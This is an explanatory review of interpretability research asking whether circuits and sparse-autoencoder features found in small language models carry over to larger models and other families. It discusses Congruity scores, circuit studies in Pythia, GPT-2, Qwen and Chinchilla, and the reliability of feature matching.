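Sun and Toneva compiled each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 more networks to reproduce its intermediate steps. These networks had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads per layer, and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that shared an algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

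This is the best evidence for the method, because the networks give nearly the same answers and differ widely in size within each group. The main reservation is that all 100 variants of an algorithm learned to imitate the same compiled transformer, so they may be more alike than networks that learned the algorithm independently, as two language models would.

An intermediate score such as 0.43 is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, the algorithm that compares gaps would accept a list of ten 5s, because all the gaps are 0, while the one that checks for alternating odd and even numbers would reject it. Someone who wants to predict mistakes should treat these as different algorithms, but for other purposes it might be enough that both sort the list and then check it.

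### GPT-2 and Pythia

The second experiment used indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by activation patching, replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their outputs on the same sentence with the two names swapped. They compared the resulting activations on 200 sentences.

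They judged the results against earlier circuit studies. They cite *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) for the claim that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, although Wang and colleagues had suspected something more complicated in GPT-2 medium. For Pythia, they used the circuits that Tigges and colleagues had traced, which resemble the GPT-2 small circuit but differ in some parts.

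Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than the others, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the name mover heads in these models may represent information in similar ways.

We would expect these averages if each family had its own algorithm, but also if Congruity only detected which family a model belonged to. Tigges and colleagues point out that the Pythia models share an architecture and a training setup. GPT-2 has a different architecture and different training data, and either difference could make its activations harder to match with Pythia's. The exceptions fit neither explanation well, so they don't settle which is right.

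A better test would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the model family, for example by comparing two models from one family that solve a task differently. A simpler control would be to repeat the comparison on sentences unrelated to the task. If the families still separated as clearly, the original scores would be weak evidence of how the models find Mary.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared ordinary next-token prediction in GPT-2 with the task of naming a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as answering "adjective" for "fluffy". Congruity between the two tasks was 0.48 across all kinds of tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation, which Sun and Toneva expected to depend mostly on grammar. It was no higher for articles and prepositions than for tokens in general.

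A model could plausibly reuse components in this way. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its most important heads between indirect object identification and a task about the colours of objects. But the Congruity score of 0.48 for all tokens is slightly higher than the average between two sorting algorithms for the same task. The score therefore has no fixed meaning across experiments, and researchers need a baseline for each one.

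### Whether the smaller model is enough

Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on indirect object identification, so interpreting the smaller one is enough. They cite the circuit study by Tigges and colleagues as confirmation, but that study reports that the circuits in the larger models have duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and that the circuit in Pythia-160M has none.

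Both models find the repeated name, discard it and output the other one, but they differ in which kinds of heads carry out these steps. Someone who had studied only Pythia-160M and wanted to stop Pythia-2.8B from detecting the repetition might disable its induction heads and find that its duplicate token heads still detected the second "John".

Congruity does not show the level of detail at which two models match. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this depends entirely on how the researcher makes the variants, and that there is surprisingly little research on how to make them. In the language models, every variant was the same trained network with some supposedly irrelevant heads altered. The definition of equivalence refers to all networks that implement the algorithm, and ten such variants cover only a tiny part of that set.

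A high score is also puzzling when the variants are this similar. If Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B scored close to 1 because siblings were closer about half the time in both families, a copy of Pythia-160M with a few irrelevant heads altered would match it no better than a model more than 17 times its size. Either the alterations disturbed the activations a great deal, or the score came from the kind of imbalance in the last row of the table above. The two percentages would help to show which.

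The procedure also requires the researcher to find out which heads in the large model are safe to alter. In this experiment, other researchers had already traced the circuits in both families. Sun and Toneva reply that a complete circuit isn't necessary, since fast methods can score all the components and pick out the unimportant ones. This would still save labour, because nobody would have to work out what each important head does. However, a method that scores each head separately could class backup heads, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, as unimportant.

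Linear comparison can also cause errors. If one network stores a quantity along a line and another stores it along a curve, there may be no linear map that converts one into the other, even if both networks perform the same steps on that quantity. Sun and Toneva acknowledge this and expect that handling curved representations would require a broader definition of a representation and a broader measure of similarity. But a more flexible comparison would also find more false matches, as happened with non-linear alignment maps. In larger models, the number of activations can also bias similarity scores.

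A high Congruity score between a small and a large model is a reason to look for the small model's algorithm in the large one, but it doesn't replace that search. A low score is hard to interpret unless the researcher can rule out differences in architecture, training data and the shape of the representations as the cause.

### Mechanisms that the test inputs miss

Congruity depends on the inputs the researcher supplies, so a mechanism in the large model that never operates on the 200 test sentences will not affect the score. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) make this objection to all measures that rely on sampled inputs and propose comparing weights instead.

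*Tensor similarity* compares networks that multiply quantities together where ordinary networks apply functions such as ReLU. Such a network computes a polynomial, so it can be completely described by a tensor, which is a multi-dimensional table of the polynomial's coefficients. Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two networks' tensors, after correcting for weight differences that don't affect the output. It equals 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function on every input, apart from a positive scaling factor.

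To test tensor similarity, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gave an image classifier a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a rare trigger. During part of its training, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the digit images and labelled those images 9. Existing measures missed the change when they were computed from only ordinary images or the raw weights. Tensor similarity detected the change and traced it to the output for 9.

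Researchers can't apply this measure to GPT-2 or Pythia, which have the wrong architecture, and the language model in the paper's experiments has only two layers. The measure also compares behaviour, so it can't distinguish two algorithms that always produce the same outputs. If a network that sorts and a network that counts gave identical outputs on every input, their tensor similarity would be 1. The measure can still reveal a hidden difference in behaviour that Congruity would not detect.

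## Comparing circuits by role, position and time of appearance

Congruity gives a single score for two whole models, so it can't show which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Researchers who have traced a circuit in both models can compare the parts directly. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways two circuits can correspond. Trott took the approach from neuroscience, where researchers match cells in different brains by what the cells do, when they are active, what they connect to and which genes they express.

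| Correspondence | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Positional | The layer, or the share of the way through the network | These heads are about halfway through both models |
| Developmental | When the components appear in training | These heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both models |
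| Relational | How the components interact with others | In both models, later induction heads read what these heads write |
| Configurational | Where the components lie in weight space or activation space | These heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott treats function as the minimum standard. Two heads that do different things don't count as the same mechanism, even if they are in the same layer and appear at the same time. Heads in different layers might well count if they do the same thing, much as evolution has produced different organs that do the same job. The other four correspondences aren't required, but agreement on them makes a match more convincing. A disagreement can also be informative if it goes along with another difference between the models, such as size.

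Induction heads are his best candidate for a mechanism that generalises, because they correspond across models in every way except their place in weight space. He counts the relational match as true by definition, since an induction circuit consists of a previous token head and an induction head. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour, and GPT-2 may produce that behaviour by passing along a position instead, so the relation needs a separate test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a test based on the weights of Pythia models. Heads with the induction attention pattern read from previous token heads in earlier layers more strongly than other heads in the same layers do.

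### Previous token heads in 36 models

To try out his scheme, Trott studied previous token heads in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went from a token to the one just before it.

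Strong previous token heads appeared at nearly the same time in all four sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all 36 models, based only on the training step, accounted for 95% of the variation in the score of a model's best head. The scores during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

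Correlations this high are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. Pythia's checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, are also sparse at this stage. They come at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so a difference of a few hundred steps would be hard to see.

The heads' positions agreed much less. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. There was little agreement between model sizes, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Since the same kind of head can form in different layers when only the seed differs, an exact match of layers is too strict a test for networks that also differ in size.

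Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their scores rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. Timing was also more similar between larger models than between smaller ones. If this trend continued, it might be safer to generalise between large models than between small ones. But the trend comes from models with at most 410 million parameters.

Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, and acknowledges that he did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions. His study therefore compares the heads' timing and position but does not establish whether they match in function, the one correspondence he considers necessary. This matters because a head can have the right attention pattern for a task without affecting the answer, which is the point of the title *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026). That study screens heads in models with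 about 1 billion parameters by their attention patterns and then ablates them.

### The John and Mary circuit at different sizes

The main earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did test function. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. One of their four tasks was indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. In the others, a model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, or pick "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

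Tigges and colleagues scored all the connections together, because testing each one separately at so many checkpoints would have taken too long. The score estimates how much the model's error would change if a connection carried information from a different input. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried information from a different input. A circuit that passes this test can do most of the task, but it may leave out other parts the model also uses.

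For indirect object identification, they went further and measured how much of each step came from heads with a known role.

| Step | Heads with a known role | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output the right name | Name mover and copy suppression heads | Their share of all heads' direct effect on the model's preference for the right name |
| Steer the name movers | S-inhibition heads | Their share of all heads' effect on the name movers |
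| Detect the repeated name | Induction and duplicate token heads | Their share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads |

Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word that appeared earlier when the model is about to predict it again. A score of 70% for the first step would mean that heads of the two known types account for 70% of the direct effect and unclassified heads account for the rest.

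The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. Once a model had formed the circuit, its scores stayed roughly level for the rest of training, even though individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, a type that continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this behaviour just as a head six layers later gained more of it, and the model's performance barely changed. If these mechanisms were identified by position, Pythia-160M would not count as having the same mechanisms as its own earlier checkpoints.

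The scores can miss differences between models. The third step counts induction heads and duplicate token heads together, so a model can score well with either. Pythia-160M could therefore score well without the duplicate token heads that the larger models have. Scoring the two types separately would show this difference.

Copy suppression heads raise a similar problem when we compare model families. They make GPT-2 small worse at the task by lowering the score of the right name, but they help Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues explain that in Pythia both names are already likely predictions by the time these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. In both families, the heads can be described as suppressing repeated predictions, but their effects on the task are opposite. A claim that they have the "same function" is therefore ambiguous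 unless it specifies whether "function" means the head's own operation or its contribution to the answer.

Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verbs, and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads share the same role in a larger model. For most of the tasks, the correlations are weak evidence of a trend, because Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and a correlation of at least 0.6 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in five. The size of a circuit also depends on how researchers look for it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the scoring method that Tigges and colleagues used needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as a slower method to reproduce the model's behaviour about equally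 well.

Their results on timing agree only partly with Trott's. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in most of the models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. But larger models did not keep learning faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters were the quickest to learn indirect object identification, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as Pythia-160M. Because all the models saw the same data, similar timing may reflect how often a skill helps predict that data more than how the models carry it out.

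Tigges and colleagues limit their claims because they studied only one family of models and chose tasks simple enough for small ones. Harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms, and large models may use different ones than small models do. Even an easy task can have a much shorter solution. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained a one-layer network with two heads to do a symbolic version of the John and Mary task perfectly. One head gathers information about the names and the other suppresses the wrong one. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's output, so this network can't implement the three-step chain found in Pythia.

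### Comparing numbers in three model families

Studies from 2026 have compared circuits across model families as well as sizes. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Four were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly.

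The researchers swapped the two numbers to get a question with the opposite answer, then patched one head's output at a time from the "yes" question into the "no" question. A score of 1 would mean the patch completely moved the model's preference to "yes". The table gives each model's top two scores. Depth is the top head's layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Top head | Depth | Its score | Second-best score |
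|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues looked for the first layer at which the answer is visible in the residual stream. They reduced the stream to the two directions along which it varied most and checked whether "yes" and "no" questions formed separate groups. In the Qwen models, the groups separated only after the layer that contains the top head, which suggests that this head and its neighbours write the answer into the stream. In Llama, the groups were separate by layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before its top head. The top heads in Llama and Gemma therefore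 seem to pass on or strengthen an answer that earlier components have computed.

Comparing the heads by position would instead have grouped Gemma with Qwen, because Gemma's top head is at almost the same relative depth as those of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Gemma's head differs from Qwen's in what it does with the information that reaches it.

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit is highly consistent within the Qwen family and does not carry over to other families. Their evidence for consistency within Qwen is mixed. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, a single earlier head feeds both of the top heads, and the strongest connection they report between heads scored 0.15 and 0.40 respectively. The strongest connection scored only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. All four models have a head that appears to write the answer, but there is much less evidence that the two larger models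 have the same connections leading up to it.

The evidence for a difference between families also has weaknesses. The researchers describe the computation in Llama as spread over many heads, but its top head scored about 2.6 times as high as its second, while the ratio in the Qwen models was at most about two. The residual stream test could miss an answer that lies outside the two directions it examines, so the Qwen models may compute the answer earlier than it seems. Family was also not the only difference, because the Llama and Gemma models were the two largest and both were trained to follow instructions. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma might have a circuit that their tools couldn't isolate.

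*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found another difference between model families. The same list of roles fits the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen models, but the families differ in how heads combine those roles. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads with more than one role mostly read several kinds of information, such as rules and facts, while in Qwen models they mostly take part in several kinds of decision.

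### One head in Qwen, many in Pythia

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh argues that the design of a model's attention matters more than the model's size. An attention head compares a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query, and copies information from a third vector, the value. Every head in Pythia computes its own queries, keys and values, but in the Qwen2.5 models, groups of six or seven heads share their keys and values, a design called grouped query attention.

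Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task.

| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing repeated random tokens | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

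These counts are consistent with the finding that circuits grow with model size, because a large circuit can still depend on a single head. Tigges and colleagues counted the components that are enough to do a task, while Venkatesh counted how many he had to remove to break it. The two studies seem to disagree about Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in its circuit for indirect objects, whereas Venkatesh found no working induction circuit, because the model did worse than chance on repeated random tokens. A head may help with names in ordinary sentences without making the model good at copying random tokens, so whether a small model counts as having the mechanism can depend on the test.

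Part of the gap between the families comes from how ablations are counted. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads, so one ablation there can do as much as several in Pythia. Sharing alone can't explain why 50 ablations in one family correspond to 1 in the other. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Separating these causes would take pairs of models that differ only in their attention. The results so far show that size doesn't explain the difference between the families, but they don't establish that grouped query attention causes it.

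In Qwen2.5, the position of the most important head also varies widely with model size. For indirect object identification, this head is in the last layer (layer 23) of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but in the first (layer 0) of the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, it stays between halfway and two-thirds of the way through the layers. Venkatesh describes the change in Qwen2.5 as a reorganisation of the circuit above a certain size, and reports a similar change for facts.

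A head in the last layer and one in the first are unlikely to do the same job. The last layer can write an answer directly to the output, whereas the first works on tokens that the model has barely begun to process. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so disabling layer 0 could ruin a model's performance on almost anything. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same layer was critical both for indirect objects and for facts, two tasks with little in common, as we would expect if disabling it damaged the model generally.

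In Venkatesh's controls, ablating a random head in a middle layer did no harm, and ablating other layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B even improved accuracy on the factual task. These controls show that layer 0 is unusually important, but not that its importance is specific to these tasks. The best evidence for a more specific effect is that Qwen2.5-1.5B without layer 0 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, instead of giving both about the same. But a badly damaged model might give a higher probability to whichever name has appeared more often. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text without layer 0 would help show whether the damage is general.

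The account of the smallest Qwen model is also inconsistent. The paper's results list one ablation as enough to break its recall of facts, but the text later gives the number as eight and treats the drop from eight to one as a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. There is other evidence for a change, since disabling layer 0 reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model, compared with 97% and 93% in the others. This suggests that the larger models depend more on their first layer. Until someone resolves the count, the evidence that their circuits shrank to a single head is weaker.

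### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks. They traced circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLPs with the highest importance scores. They counted a component as part of the task's circuit if it was in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

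They then ablated each circuit and measured the damage to every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the number of percentage points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls when the circuit for task $B$ is missing, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\mathrm{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 50 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 49 points on average. The gap is then 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly more important for addition than the others.

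The actual gap averaged 0.7 points with the scoring method Tigges and colleagues used, and 5.4 points with another method. Most of the circuits would still have passed the usual test of importance, because ablating them did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. They were also stable across examples. In the median case, 89% of the components that mattered for a single example belonged to the task's circuit. However, most of the components in these circuits were useful across tasks.

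Li and Subramani also measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but circuits found for the same task with two different scoring methods had an overlap of only 0.23. A researcher who traced a small model with one method and a large model with the other could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

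In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLPs, and one of the three attention heads directed most of its attention to the start of the text whatever the task. This weakens the argument that two tasks with shared components, such as GPT-2 medium's tasks about names and colours, also share an algorithm. The shared components may just be ones the model needs for any task.

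The same reasoning applies between models. If a small and a large model both need their middle MLPs for addition, but also need them for everything else, we learn almost nothing from the match about how they add. *Beyond Patching* (2026) shows how a convincing pattern can hide this problem. It grouped 12 tasks by how similar their circuits were, and the groups were almost identical in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Both models had one group for subject-verb agreement and another for recalling facts, for example. But the nine heads it identified as universal in Pythia-160M had a noticeable effect on only two tasks, both about gender, and random sets of nine heads affected those tasks at least as much.

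This objection applies less to the role scores for indirect object identification than to the counts of components. A name mover has to copy a name, and the score measures its effect on the choice between two names, so a general-purpose MLP could not be counted as one. The objection applies more to induction heads and duplicate token heads, since many tasks involve repetition. Researchers could check a match by ablating the matching parts in each model and seeing whether performance drops more on the task than on unrelated ones.

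Using smaller components makes circuits more specific but less consistent. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons inside the MLPs, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points, but the task's circuit contained a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a single example. That leaves very little to look for in another model, whose neurons would be different anyway.

### Abilities that small models lack

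All these comparisons require a small model that can do the task. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how language models in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Only the largest of the three models could do this task. The 70-billion-parameter model gave the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model did so 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, though it did slightly better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. There was therefore no circuit in the smaller models to carry over to the largest. The researchers suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because it is inherently hard. If so, a small model trained on more of these questions might have learned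 it.

Activation patching and similar tools still worked on the large model, and Lieberum and colleagues wrote in an informal summary that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale". Just 45 of the more than 5,000 heads and MLPs accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter, and patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance.

Lieberum and colleagues found that the "correct letter" heads Chinchilla uses to answer multiple-choice questions attend to the letters themselves. Earlier heads collect information from the text of the right answer, and the correct letter heads use it to select the matching letter. Based on induction heads in small models, one would instead have expected Chinchilla to attach each letter to the text of its answer, find the right text and copy the letter from there.

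The researchers' description of these heads was only partly right even for Chinchilla. They proposed that the heads look for the "Nth item in a list", and found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce the heads' effect on normal questions. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the same three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. Part of what the heads use is therefore specific to the usual letters. If researchers test two models only on the usual format, a functional match between them could also fail on other formats.

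*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) analyses how three larger models, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, track what the characters in a story believe. Suppose Ana fills a jug with milk and Tom fills a glass with juice, and neither sees what the other does. According to the paper, the model links each character, container and drink by storing tags at the drink's position in the text. When a question asks what Ana thinks is in the jug, the model uses her tag and the jug's to find the tag for the drink, then uses that tag to retrieve the word "milk". This account describes which information moves between which positions, so it can apply to models with different numbers of attention heads. But the researchers chose these three models because they were good at the task, so the results don't show whether smaller, less reliable models use a cruder version of the same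 mechanism.

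## Matching individual features between models

Two models could pass the same information between layers using different attention heads, so comparing their circuits may miss a similarity. Researchers therefore compare the models' features as well. If features match, someone who has worked out what a feature means in a small model can look for the matching feature in a larger one instead of interpreting the larger model from scratch. Because a single neuron often responds to several features, most recent work uses sparse autoencoders to find them.

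### Training a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a long list, its *dictionary*. Researchers train it on activations from one place in the model, whose own weights stay fixed. In a common version, it computes

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$$

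Here $x$ is the vector of activations at one token, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. The encoder, $W_{\text{enc}}$, computes a score for every feature, and ReLU and TopK keep only the $k$ largest positive scores. Each column of the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its score. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2/\|x\|^2$, usually with an extra term that revives features that have stopped firing.

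A typical dictionary has 32,768 features for activations of 2,048 numbers and allows 128 features to be active at once. Training finds features that reconstruct the activations well, without measuring what the features mean. Researchers work that out afterwards from the text on which each feature is most active.

### Pairing features by when they fire

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 12 in another. If both dictionaries come from the same model, researchers can compare the features' directions. Two different models have different activation spaces, so researchers usually compare when the features fire. They run both models on the same text, record every feature's activation at every token, and pair the features whose activations correlate most strongly across the two dictionaries.

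Suppose we take three features from a small model's dictionary (pets, months and percent signs) and three from a large model's larger dictionary (dogs, cats and months). The text consists of the tokens "dog", "puppy", "hound", "cat", "May", "July", "%" and "the". Each feature has the value 1 on tokens it applies to and 0 on the others, which gives these correlations:

| Small model's feature | Dogs | Cats | Months |
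|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.77 | 0.38 | −0.58 |
| Months | −0.45 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| Percent signs | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.22 |

The month features in the two models match perfectly. The small model's percent-sign feature correlates best with the large model's cat feature, but the correlation is only −0.14, so researchers need a minimum correlation for a match. If the minimum is 0.7, the small model's pet feature matches the large model's dog feature, and the cat feature has no match. Cats then look like something only the large model represents, although the pet feature also fires on "cat".

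This is an example of *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature in one dictionary corresponds to several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. Replacing "hound" with "kitten" in the text would change the pets feature's correlation with each of the dog and cat features to 0.58, so neither pair would pass, even though the models are the same. The sum of the dog and cat features matches the pets feature perfectly in both texts, but a method that pairs single features can't detect this.

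Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features this way in an early comparison of language models. The model pairs included Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion. Both models in a pair had the same tokenizer, so their tokens corresponded one to one. The researchers discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no word in common among their five most activating tokens, and pairs in which several features were matched to the same partner. About 20% of the feature pairs usually remained.

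Lan and colleagues then tested whether the surviving features were arranged similarly in the two models' spaces. They measured how well a linear transformation could align the two sets of feature directions. The score was 0.70 for one pair of middle layers in the two Gemma models, compared with 0.009 when they shuffled the feature pairs. They had paired the features by when they fire, without using their directions, so this is good evidence that the models share some structure.

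The 20% is harder to interpret, because a low match rate can reflect differences between the dictionaries as well as between the models. When Lan and colleagues compared a Gemma model with its own instruction-tuned version, about 50% of pairs survived. Only 7% did for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, closely related models of the same size, perhaps because their dictionaries differed in type and size. Dictionary quality also mattered. With public dictionaries trained on around 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs survived, compared with 2% to 4% for dictionaries that the researchers trained themselves on 100 million tokens.

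### Two dictionaries for one model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two dictionaries for the same model, Pythia-160M, to find out how much of the mismatch comes from the dictionaries. They trained both on the same data in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They then paired the features one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder's vectors and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

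Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might conclude that the model has no feature for such citations.

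For Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared between seeds. The Llama dictionary also had four times as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less even on the same model, so this result does not show that larger models have less stable features. The overlap increased with longer training and with an older training method that penalises the total activation instead of fixing the number of active features. Earlier studies that used this method with smaller dictionaries found over 90% of features shared between seeds.

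A match rate between two models means little without a baseline match rate between two dictionaries for the same model. Suppose two models share 40% of their features under some matching rule. If two dictionaries for one of the models share 42% under the same rule, the models hardly differ by this measure, but if the dictionaries share 90%, the models differ a great deal. The dictionaries used for the baseline must start from independent seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed, and they think this probably contributed to an earlier report of matches between neighbouring layers.

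The amount of training data also has a large effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same rule as Paulo and Belrose, but also reported results under a looser one, which counts a match whenever the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, even if the two features are dissimilar. The table shows their results for one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B.

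| Training tokens | Both pairings give the same partner | Cosine similarities are also at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The looser criterion gives some poor matches. In one example, a feature for medical words was matched with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. The dictionaries trained on less data still often reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that two dictionaries contain the same features.

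The true agreement between independent runs may be lower than these figures. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights.

### Which features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds every activation vector from a few *atomic* features in a fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features still recovers the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries recover more. On this view, dictionaries differ mainly in which rarer features they recover.

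The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the cube root of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary eight times larger is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the guaranteed number.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. When they trained dictionaries of equal size on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. As a comparison, they repeated this with principal components, the directions along which the vectors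 vary most. At most 15% of those matched, and usually almost none did.

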